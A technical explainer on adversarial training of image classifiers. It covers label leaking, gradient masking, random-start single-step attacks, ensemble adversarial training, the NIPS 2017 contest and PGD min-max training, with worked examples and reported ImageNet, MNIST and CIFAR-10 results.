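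The transfer rate somewhat understates the danger of iterated FGSM, because that attack more often fools the model it was computed on. When attacks were computed on one copy of Inception v3, the other copy misclassified 52% of all 1,000 images with FGSM and 51% with iterated FGSM. The iterated least-likely-class attack was much weaker on this measure too, with an error rate of 32%, and about 22% of the images would have been misclassified without any attack.

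Kurakin and colleagues inferred from these results that their adversarially trained network had indirect protection against black-box attacks. The network resisted single-step attacks, which transfer well between models. Multi-step attacks defeated it, but they transfer poorly, so an attacker without access to the network would have trouble using them.

The inference holds only if multi-step attacks transfer poorly in general, and they do not. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes a version of iterated FGSM in which each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps. As the number of steps grew from 1 to 10, ordinary iterated FGSM fooled other networks less often, while the new version's success rate stayed high.

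The other premise, that the network would resist single-step attacks generated from other networks, was untested because none of the four networks in the transfer experiment had been adversarially trained. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested it on the 2016 network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) and found that the network misclassified single-step examples generated from ordinary networks more often than those generated from itself.

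## Label leaking: when attacked images are easier to classify than clean ones

Kurakin and colleagues trained their main ImageNet network on least-likely-class steps partly because FGSM had given them an odd result. A network that they trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked photographs more accurately than the originals. A second network, with the same settings but with the least-likely-class step in both training and testing, behaved as expected. (Both used half the learning rate of the main experiments, so the second network's figures differ slightly from the main network's.)

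| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Here and below, ε is on the 0-to-255 scale except for MNIST. At ε = 8, the FGSM-trained network's error rate was 23.4% on clean images and 11.3% on attacked ones. The attack must have turned at least 12.1% of all images from wrong to right, which is more than half of the network's mistakes on clean images. Accuracy on attacked images also rose as ε went from 2 to 8, even though a larger ε lets the attacker change each image more. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that FGSM also pushed most misclassified clean images into the correct class in a CIFAR-10 network whose single-step training had broken down.

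### What counts as a leaked label

Kurakin and colleagues define the effect image by image. Let A(x, y) be an attack that uses the true label y, A′(x) a corresponding attack that does not, and f the network's answer. The network leaks the label of x if

f(A(x, y)) = y and f(A′(x)) ≠ y.

The network classifies the attacked image correctly if the attacker used the true label to create it, and incorrectly otherwise.

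The number of leaked labels depends on the choice of A′, which the definition leaves open. If A′ is FGSM with the network's predicted label in place of the true one, the two attacks are identical on every image the network classifies correctly, so only images it misclassifies when clean can count as leaks. If A′ is the least-likely-class step, the two attacks usually differ, and some images will count only because A′ is the stronger attack on them.

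Kurakin and colleagues applied this definition to the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014, and found that it leaked labels too. The leak was largest at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, where it affected 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed it from the overall accuracy because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected. Kurakin and colleagues list seven attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.5 at which the error rate was higher on attacked digits than on clean ones.

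Label leaking also had little room to raise accuracy on MNIST. A network that classifies more than 99% of the 10,000 clean test digits correctly makes fewer than 100 mistakes that leaking could correct. The ImageNet network made about 11,700 mistakes on its 50,000 test images.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) uses the term more loosely, applying it when a network is more accurate under large perturbations than under small ones. By that standard, the network trained and tested on least-likely-class steps also leaks, since its accuracy rose from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8, although neither its training attack nor its test attack used the true label. A single step that overshoots the most harmful point can produce such a rise without revealing anything about the label, so the 2016 definition seems more useful.

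### How the label gets into the image

In the two-class linear model from the MNIST discussion, for example, FGSM changes an image by −εy · sign(w). The label y is +1 or −1, so only two changes are possible, and one is the negative of the other. If the weights have signs (+, −, +) and ε is 8, the change is (−8, +8, −8) for an image labeled +1 and (+8, −8, +8) for an image labeled −1. Anyone who knows the signs of the weights and can detect the pattern in the attacked image can determine the label.

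The perturbation can be easy to detect even though no pixel changes by much. Consider a sum that adds the pixel values where the weight is positive and subtracts those where it is negative. On an image with 3,072 values, an attack that changes each value by 8 shifts this sum by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576, down for one label and up for the other. If clean pixel values were independent with a standard deviation of 60, the sum would typically vary by about 3,300 between images, so the shift would be more than seven times as large. Real pixel values are not independent, but the calculation shows how small changes to thousands of them can add up to a strong signal.

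If the attack uses the predicted label, which is the sign of the model's score s, instead of the true one, the change becomes −ε · sign(s) · sign(w). This depends only on the image and the weights, so its direction reveals the model's prediction for the clean image but adds no information about the true label.

With more than two classes the label enters in much the same way. If z_k is the network's raw score for class k and p_k its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

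∇ₓL(x, y) = Σₖ pₖ∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y.

The true label decides which class's gradient the attacker subtracts. The blogger jackhaha363, in *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, argues from this formula that images of the same class should receive similar perturbations, since they activate the network in similar ways. To test the idea, the blogger took a three-layer network with random, untrained weights, computed its input gradients on MNIST with the true labels, and kept only the signs. A simple linear classifier then recovered the labels from the signs with about 96% accuracy. (The post has "error", evidently by mistake.)

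That is suggestive, but the experiment lacks a control. The gradient signs depend partly on which units the digit activates, so they contain some information about the digit itself as well as the label. Computing the gradients with random labels, and checking whether the classifier recovered those labels rather than the true digits, would have separated the two sources of information.

### Why a network can profit from the leak

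A linear model cannot use leaked labels to classify images attacked using its own gradient more accurately than clean ones. The perturbation reveals the label, but it always moves the model's score towards the wrong class by ε‖w‖₁. If training changed the weights to exploit this pattern, the attack would change with them. A network with hidden layers can exploit the pattern because its output at distance ε can differ from what its gradient at the clean image would predict.

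A second invented example shows this. Suppose that one pixel has the same value in every clean image, and let d be the change that the attacker makes to it. The rest of the image contributes a score c, which the attacker cannot alter, and the network's total score is

s = c + d − d³/32,

with a positive score meaning the label +1. At the clean image the score rises with d. For an image with the true label +1, FGSM with ε = 8 therefore lowers the pixel by the full 8. But at d = −8 the cubic term has taken over, and the pixel adds 8 to the score instead of reducing it. For the label −1 everything happens in reverse. The table follows two images whose true label is +1, one that the network initially gets right (c = 1) and one that it gets wrong (c = −1).

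| Attack | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (right) | −1 (wrong) |
| FGSM with the true label | 9 (right) | 7 (right) |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 9 (right) | −9 (wrong) |
| Iterated FGSM with the true label, ten steps of 1 | −1 (wrong) | −3 (wrong) |

FGSM corrects the network's mistake when it uses the true label. With the predicted label, the mistake remains and accuracy is the same as on clean images. The iterated attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it settles between d = −3 and d = −4, where the score stops falling. It makes the network misclassify both images, even though it uses the true label throughout.

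Real networks show a similar curve. jackhaha363 trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples in half of each batch, and measured 92.12% accuracy on clean images and 94.81% on attacked ones at ε = 6. As ε grew, the loss along the FGSM direction rose to a peak and then fell, and by ε = 6 it was lower than at the clean image.

This bending of the loss is a form of gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues also found in the 2016 network trained on least-likely-class steps. Masking alone can make an attack harmless, but for the attack to correct many of the network's mistakes, as it does in label leaking, the perturbation has to carry information about the correct label.

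### The comparison of one-step methods

Kurakin and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network with each of several single-step methods and compared the networks after 90,000 updates. They tested most of them on FGSM examples generated using the true label.

| Training attack | Uses the true label | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
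| FGSM | Yes | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | No | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Step that raises the entropy of the output | No | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step towards a random class | No | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least-likely-class step | No | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Gradient scaled to total length ε* | Yes | 76.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
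| Gradient scaled to a largest entry of ε* | Yes | 75.6% | 52.2% | 30.9% | 25.0% |

*Tested with the least-likely-class step, so not directly comparable with the other rows.

FGSM training gave the highest accuracy under attack, because of label leaking, and the lowest accuracy on clean images. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommended stepping towards a random class or the least likely class instead, which lowered clean accuracy by about half a point.

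Predicted-label FGSM did surprisingly badly as a training attack. Accuracy at ε = 8 was 40.9% after training on it, compared with 85.3% after training on ordinary FGSM. The two attacks make the same change to every image that the network classifies correctly and differ only on images it gets wrong. On those images, the predicted-label version lowers the probability of a wrong class, which may well help the network. Kurakin and colleagues did not explain why this makes such a large difference.

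The entropy step, which is meant to make the network less certain without targeting any class, gave results in between. The two methods in the bottom rows use the gradient's values instead of its signs. Scaling the whole gradient to length ε produces a tiny perturbation. An Inception v3 input has about 268,000 values, so at ε = 16 the root-mean-square change is about 0.03 per value. The network in effect trained on clean images, and its 26.4% at ε = 8 is close to the 27.2% that an ordinarily trained network scored under the same attack in the main experiments.

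Adversarial training without true labels may not fully prevent label leaking. The network trained on random-class steps scored 76.5% under true-label FGSM at ε = 8, slightly above its clean accuracy of 76.4%. The difference is within the sampling error of about 0.4 points on 50,000 images, but accuracy under this attack also rose from 73.0% at ε = 2 to 76.5% at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues saw similar rises when they used other single-step attacks to test a network trained on least-likely-class steps, and they attributed them to label leaking.

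### The true label or the narrow set of examples?

Kurakin and colleagues attribute label leaking to single-step methods that use the true label. They argue that these methods apply a simple, predictable transformation that the network can learn to recognise. Mądry and colleagues instead emphasise that FGSM produces "a very restricted set of adversarial examples", to which the network overfits. At the large attack sizes they used, networks trained with FGSM did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. At smaller sizes, they found FGSM a reasonable training attack because the loss is often linear enough for it to find examples close to those PGD finds.

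The 2016 experiments suggest that label leaking requires both an attack that uses the true label and a restricted set of adversarial examples. Iterated FGSM uses the true label, but the leak disappeared with it. The leak also disappeared with the least-likely-class step, which is about as restricted as FGSM because it too moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε after one gradient. The two accounts overlap, since Kurakin and colleagues also appeal to predictability. They suppose that the leak vanished with multi-step attacks because the resulting examples are more diverse and harder to predict. The one-pixel example offers a further reason, that an attacker who recomputes the gradient does not jump over the harmful region.

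The accounts lead to different remedies: generating the training examples without the true label, or replacing the single-step attack. Removing the label stops the leak but leaves the network open to multi-step attacks, as the main 2016 network was. That evidence suggests Mądry and colleagues identified the more serious fault.

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) report label leaking "even without providing true labels" when generating adversarial images, and call it a natural result of adversarial training. They avoided true labels only in training, where they used least-likely-class steps. The leak appeared when they tested with FGSM, which does use the true label, so their result need not contradict the 2016 explanation.

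| Test attack on the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy 92.3%) | – | – |
| Least-likely-class step | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| FGSM with the true label | 86.0% | 95.2% |

Accuracy on attacked images exceeded accuracy on clean images only when the test attack used the true label. This fits the view that label leaking requires the true label to be used somewhere, but it also shows that leaving true labels out of training does not prevent leaking when the test attack uses them.

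The gradient formula suggests why the network would respond to a signal that its training attack never deliberately gave it. When a network is confident, the least-likely-class step moves the image roughly along ∇ₓz_LL − ∇ₓz_pred, towards the least likely class and away from the predicted one. Late in training, the network gets most training images right, so the predicted class is nearly always the true class. The network could therefore learn to predict whatever class a perturbation points away from. True-label FGSM would then trigger the same response, including on test images that the network would otherwise misclassify. This is a conjecture, and the predicted-label row in the ImageNet comparison is evidence against it. That attack also points away from the true class on every correctly classified image, but the network learned very little from training on it.

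Na and colleagues offer a different explanation. They measured the correlation between the loss gradients at clean and attacked versions of 128 test images. In networks trained on least-likely-class steps, the average correlation turned slightly negative at attack sizes between about 1 and 3. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss. They also found that FGSM images and least-likely-class images have similar gradients, which would explain why training on one kind of image affects the response to the other.

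This explains well why accuracy rises with ε. It is less convincing as a full explanation of why accuracy exceeds the clean level, because the least-likely-class step also became less harmful as ε grew, yet accuracy under it stayed below the clean 92.3%. The correlation describes the shape of the loss, but following that shape corrects mistakes because the step is computed from the true label.

More varied training images reduced label leaking, as Mądry and colleagues' account would predict. When Na and colleagues added single-step examples computed on other, ordinarily trained networks, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 fell from 95.2% to 72.9%. When they instead added iterated examples computed on an adversarially trained network, it fell to 66.7%. Both networks withstood iterated FGSM better than the original, with accuracies of 21.1% and 33.4% at ε = 4, compared with 9.2%.

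Some researchers suspect that label leaking affects more attacks than the 2016 paper allowed. jackhaha363 points out that images of one class may tend to share a least likely class, in which case even the attack that targets that class would carry a trace of the true label. That may be so, but the network can already compute its least likely class from the clean image, so the attack adds no new information. In both experiments that used this single-step attack for training and testing, accuracy stayed below the clean level. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, argue that label-based training attacks in general leak labels, and propose perturbing images without labels by moving the features of a whole batch. The leak disappears under iterated FGSM, which is evidence against so broad a claim. However, He, Li and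 colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, found that some networks trained on single-step attacks often predict whatever label the attacker used, even a random one.

### Choosing an attack and checking the result

For single-step training, the 2016 results support stepping towards a random class or the least likely one. Multi-step training can use the true label because label leaking disappears with multi-step attacks.

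Vivek and colleagues instead prefer FGSM for single-step training. They found that it lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network more than steps towards a random class or the least likely class. It also did the most damage to networks trained on each of the three attacks. They argue that stronger attacks make for better training. But an attack's strength against an ordinarily trained network is a poor predictor of what happens when a network trains on it. In their own tests, FGSM-trained networks did badly on FGSM examples computed on earlier versions of the same network, saved during training. They propose adding such examples to the training batches, so that the network doesn't train only on attacks against its current weights.

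For single-step tests, Kurakin and colleagues advise against any attack that uses the true label and suggest using the predicted label instead. According to the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library, its version of FGSM uses the model's predictions unless the user supplies labels, in order to avoid label leaking. A predicted-label attack may still correct a mistake by accident, because it pushes a misclassified image away from the wrong class. The tester should therefore count every image that the network misclassifies when clean as a failure, even if the network classifies it correctly under attack.

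Kurakin and colleagues also mention an attack that maximises the cross-entropy between the network's full output on the clean image and its output on the attacked one. The attack first needs to shift the image by a small random amount, because the cross-entropy is lowest at the clean image and so its gradient there is zero.

Removing the true label from a single-step attack prevents label leaking but does not make the attack strong. In the one-pixel example, predicted-label FGSM left accuracy at the clean level, although ten small steps could fool the network on both images. A robustness test therefore also needs a multi-step attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends checking that multi-step attacks do more damage than single-step ones, and treats an attack as probably flawed if it succeeds less often as the allowed change grows. The FGSM test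 on ImageNet would have failed the second check between ε = 2 and ε = 8.

Accuracy that is higher under attack than on clean images is an even clearer warning. The limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε always allows δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, so an allowed attack already exists for any image the network misclassifies when clean. The share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change therefore cannot exceed its clean accuracy, for any network and any ε. When a test reports 88.7% accuracy under attack and 76.6% without it, the attack was less effective than leaving the photographs unchanged. Accuracy under attack that is below clean accuracy does not rule out label leaking, however, since the MNIST network leaked labels while its accuracy under attack stayed well below its clean accuracy.

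## How single-step training can hide a network's weakness

Kurakin and colleagues trained their main ImageNet network on attacks that didn't use the true labels, and it still failed against iterated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined that network in 2017 and found that training had mostly weakened the single-step attack and had done much less to make the network robust. This effect is called gradient masking. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that it breaks the attacker's search without moving the boundaries between classes much.

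### Two solutions with the same training loss

The min-max form of adversarial training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Finding that maximum exactly is not practical, so single-step training replaces it with L(x_FGSM, y), the loss after one gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for a sufficiently flexible network, the replacement has at least two very different solutions:

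- No allowed change does much harm, so L(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L ≈ 0.
- The loss curves so sharply near the image that one gradient leads the attacker to a harmless point, so L(x_FGSM, y) is far below max L.

They call the second solution degenerate. Both solutions give a low training loss, because training never calculates max L. The attack also depends on the weights that training is adjusting, so training can lower the loss either by improving the network's answers or by weakening the attack.

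An invented example with two classes and one relevant pixel shows the difference. Let d be the change to the pixel, and let the margin be the score of the true class minus the score of the other, so that the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Network A ignores the pixel and always has a margin of 4. Network B has a margin of

4 + d − 2d · exp(−d²).

At the clean image, B's margin falls as the pixel gets brighter, so FGSM with ε = 8 brightens it by 8. But the slope reverses before the pixel has changed by half a unit, and further brightening raises the margin, so the attacker should have darkened the pixel instead.

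| Change to the pixel | Loss of network A | Loss of network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 0.018 | below 0.001 |
| Worst allowed change | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Training on clean and FGSM images uses only the first two rows, where B does slightly better than A. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

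### Measuring the masking

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether training actually reaches the degenerate solution by comparing the least-likely-class step with an iterated attack on 1,000 test images. They defined the approximation ratio as the loss after the single step divided by the loss after the iterated attack. It averaged 19% for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. For a second design, Inception-ResNet v2, the same training lowered it from 17% to 8%. Robustness to both attacks would lower both losses, so it would not necessarily lower the ratio. Measured against the maximum possible loss, the ratios may be lower still, since the iterated attack may also miss that maximum.

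The direction of the attack changed too. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. If both attacks moved every pixel by the full ε, the share of pixels they moved in the same direction would have fallen from 56.5% to 51%, just above the 50% expected by chance.

The average size of the gradient had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, which is evidence against another possible explanation for the weak attacks, that the loss had become flat around each image. Plots of the loss around individual images showed that it curved sharply close to the clean image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further out.

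For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues also tried up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations, each aligned with the gradient, and counted how many fooled the network. With the adversarially trained network, at ε of 10 or more (on the 0-to-255 scale), none worked for about 80% of the images, and at least 90 worked for most of the rest. That split fits gradient masking, because the network was very easy to fool on the images where the gradient was useful to an attacker.

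### Attacks transferred from other networks

An attacker can get around a misleading gradient by using the gradient of another network. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images from several networks, using least-likely-class steps at ε = 16, and tested each network's images on the others. The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images, so lower is better for the defender.

| Network under attack | Own gradient | Gradient of Inception v4 | Gradient of ordinary Inception v3 | Gradient of ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 |
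|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | – | 42.1% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% | 38.0% | – |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Attacking it with its own gradient raised that error rate by less than 5 percentage points, while images crafted on Inception v4 raised it by 14. An attacker who has a network's weights can also submit transferred images, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one is not the best white-box attack available.

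The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 may have been an early case, since it misclassified slightly more FGSM examples made on another network than examples made on itself. Tramèr and colleagues found a much larger gap in later MNIST experiments with an ε of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. One convolutional network misclassified 3.7% of its own FGSM examples and 29.3% of those from another network.

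Images computed on the adversarially trained networks also fooled ordinary networks less often. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images computed on the ordinary Inception v3 but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network had made the attack itself weaker, as well as learning to resist it. That seems right, but the images were not weak against every target. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 35.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, about the same share as for images from ordinary networks.

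### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading curvature lies close to the clean image, an attacker can move away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM does this with a random step of size α:

x′ = x + α · sign(z), with each zᵢ drawn from a normal distribution,
x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′L(x′, y)).

R+FGSM still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues set α to ε/2, so a pixel ends up ε away from its original value if the random step and the gradient step go in the same direction, and back where it started if they don't. About half of the pixels therefore do not change. If the loss were linear, R+FGSM would on average raise it only half as much as FGSM.

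It did more damage than two ordinary gradient steps to every network they tested. For these tests they used the least-likely-class version, again at ε = 16.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
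| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Starting with a random step also caused more errors than starting with a gradient step, which means that the gradient at the clean image was a worse guide than a random direction. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, however, two gradient steps caused more errors.

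Network B shows how a random first step can help an attacker. With α = 4, the random step darkens the pixel by 4 half of the time. The gradient there leads the attacker to darken the pixel further, to −8, where the network makes a mistake. The other half of the time, the second step returns the pixel to its clean value. Iterated FGSM with steps of 1 would get stuck moving between 0 and 1. Real images have thousands of pixels, and iterated attacks on the 2016 network did not get stuck like this.

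The random step makes attacks weaker when the attacker has no access to the target, because R+FGSM images transfer less well. Those made on Inception v4 caused 31.4% error in the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% without the random step.

On MNIST, a network trained on R+FGSM examples had over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. In a note added in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues say that other researchers had since made a similar single-step method work by tuning the sizes of the random and gradient steps.

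### Masking without label leaking

Label leaking cannot explain these results, because masking appeared even when training did not use the true label. On ImageNet, neither the training attack nor the test attack used the true label. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained with FGSM but used the predicted label to avoid leaking.

A network can also show masking and label leaking together. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean and true-label FGSM images at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 94.0% on clean images and 98.5% under FGSM, which suggests label leaking. Its accuracy was 78.7% on FGSM images generated from another network and 0.01% under 20-step PGD, so FGSM missed nearly all of the network's weaknesses.

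Vivek and Babu also tracked how the masking developed. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD raised this network's loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden form of this change. In a network trained on PGD examples, the two attacks raised the loss by similar amounts throughout training.

### Checking for masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several warning signs of gradient masking. Besides the two checks from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (comparing single-step with multi-step attacks, and small values of ε with large ones), they name three:

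- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on ε fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

Single-step black-box attacks did more damage to the 2016 network than single-step white-box attacks did. But the network would have passed a test of whether multi-step attacks do more damage than single-step ones, because its gradients misled an attacker who used only one gradient.

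A transfer test can also miss the problem. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained network was 40.5% accurate under white-box FGSM and 72.5% accurate on FGSM images from another network. White-box attacks normally lower accuracy more than transferred ones, so this result looked normal, but the network was only 2.8% accurate under PGD.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish masking that a network learns from masking that designers build in, for example with a preprocessing step that has no usable gradient. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on built-in masking. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

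Gradient masking has persisted. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking in that defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data so confident that rounding reduced their gradients to zero. Masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring its degree.

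### Ensemble adversarial training

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some adversarial examples come from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Training cannot weaken these examples by distorting the network's own loss surface, so it can lower the loss on them only by making the network classify them better.

For each batch of 16 images, the program randomly picked a source, either the current network or one of two or three fixed networks with ordinary training. It then replaced half of the images with single-step least-likely-class examples computed on that source. Examples from fixed networks take less computation during training because their networks' gradients can be computed once, in advance, for the whole training set. Training still took longer, with about 280 passes through the data for Inception v3, compared with 187 in 2016.

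To test the result, the researchers transferred 20 attacks from three networks they had not used in training. The last column of the table gives the error rate under the most damaging of these attacks.

| Network | Clean error | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
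| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training reduced Inception v3's error under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to 33.4%. Clean error rose slightly, so the error that the worst attack added to it fell by more, from 18.8 points to 9.2. But the last column understates the error an attacker could cause by choosing the best of the 20 attacks separately for each image.

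The third fixed network reduced transferred error by only 0.6 points and raised white-box error by 13.3 points. Tramèr and colleagues therefore think that variety in the training examples helped only a little, and that the main benefit came from computing examples on networks that training could not change.

Masking also decreased. The approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, close to the 19% of an ordinary network. Two gradient steps now caused more errors than a random step followed by one gradient step.

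But more informative gradients did not make the network robust. Its error rates under white-box iterated attacks were similar to those of the 2016 network, which had misclassified more than 98% of images at ε = 16. Vivek and Babu found the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where their three ensemble-trained networks kept 81% to 89% accuracy on FGSM images generated from other networks, but between 0.9% and 7.1% under white-box PGD.

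Tramèr and colleagues proved a limited guarantee for transferred attacks. With high probability, the error under a future attack is at most the training error, plus a term for how much that attack differs from the training attacks, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The guarantee is useful only if future attacks are not much stronger than those in training. For networks on the scale of ImageNet, the researchers thought stronger guarantees were out of reach and relied on experiments.

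### The NIPS 2017 contest and later attacks

A contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017 gave the method a harder test. Google Brain, which organised it, ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, with ε set to 4, 8, 12 or 16, and scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first development round, with 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network's accuracy on them without an attack was 97.9%.

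Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so other teams could compute attacks directly on it. In the final round, it ranked 56th of 107 defences. Its average score was 77.3%, but the most damaging attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. The team that won both attack tracks used the iterated attack from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. For the track in which any wrong answer counted, they computed the attack on eight networks at once, including three with ensemble training.

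Many of the leading defences still built on the published network. One team randomly altered each image before passing it to that network. Its defence kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, the best worst-case result in the contest. The overall winner used a separate network to remove perturbations and averaged 95.3% accuracy, but fell to 11.8% against one attack.

Transferred attacks have become much stronger since then. In their 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best one reduced the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 to 22% accuracy at ε = 16, compared with 73% in their own tests. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) describes an attack computed on ordinary copies of Inception v3 and v4. It succeeded between 82.5% and 90.0% of the time against the three ensemble-trained networks. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues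 considered multi-step adversarial training the leading approach, even against black-box attacks.

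## PGD training: the min-max method and its results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ensemble adversarial training protected networks against many transferred attacks, but iterated attacks still defeated them when the attacker had the weights. Also in 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead trained on the iterated attacks themselves. Kurakin and colleagues had tried this on ImageNet without success. Mądry and colleagues used the much smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, trained only on attacked images, and started every attack from a random point.

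### The min-max problem

They wrote the aim of training as one formula:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

Here θ is the network's weights and E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation with the weights fixed, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by adjusting them. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

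The min-max formula is appealing because a low enough value rules out every allowed attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. If the cross-entropy loss on an image stays below log 2 (about 0.69) under every allowed change, the network gives the true class more than half of the probability and so classifies the image correctly.

However, a higher loss does not always mean a mistake. Suppose there are three classes and the true one comes first. Probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% give a cross-entropy loss of 0.92 and a right answer, while 45%, 55% and 0% give a loss of 0.80 and a wrong one. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can therefore miss a successful attack. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* treats this as a basic weakness of the min-max method.

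Two groups had already posed adversarial training as a min-max problem in 2015, but they considered the inner problem too hard to solve and used single-step attacks instead.

### Updating the weights at the attacked point

A change in the weights changes the loss on the attacked image and may also change which attack is worst. Both effects influence the worst-case loss, but the training loop leaves out the second by computing an ordinary gradient with the attacked image held fixed.

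Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1966, gives conditions under which this is correct. For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss and φ(θ) its maximum over δ. Suppose that the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the slope of φ in a direction h is

φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*) over all worst changes δ*.

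If there is only one worst change δ*, this reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*), the gradient that the training loop uses. It has no term for how δ* moves as θ changes because δ* already maximizes g, so a small allowed shift in δ* can barely increase g.

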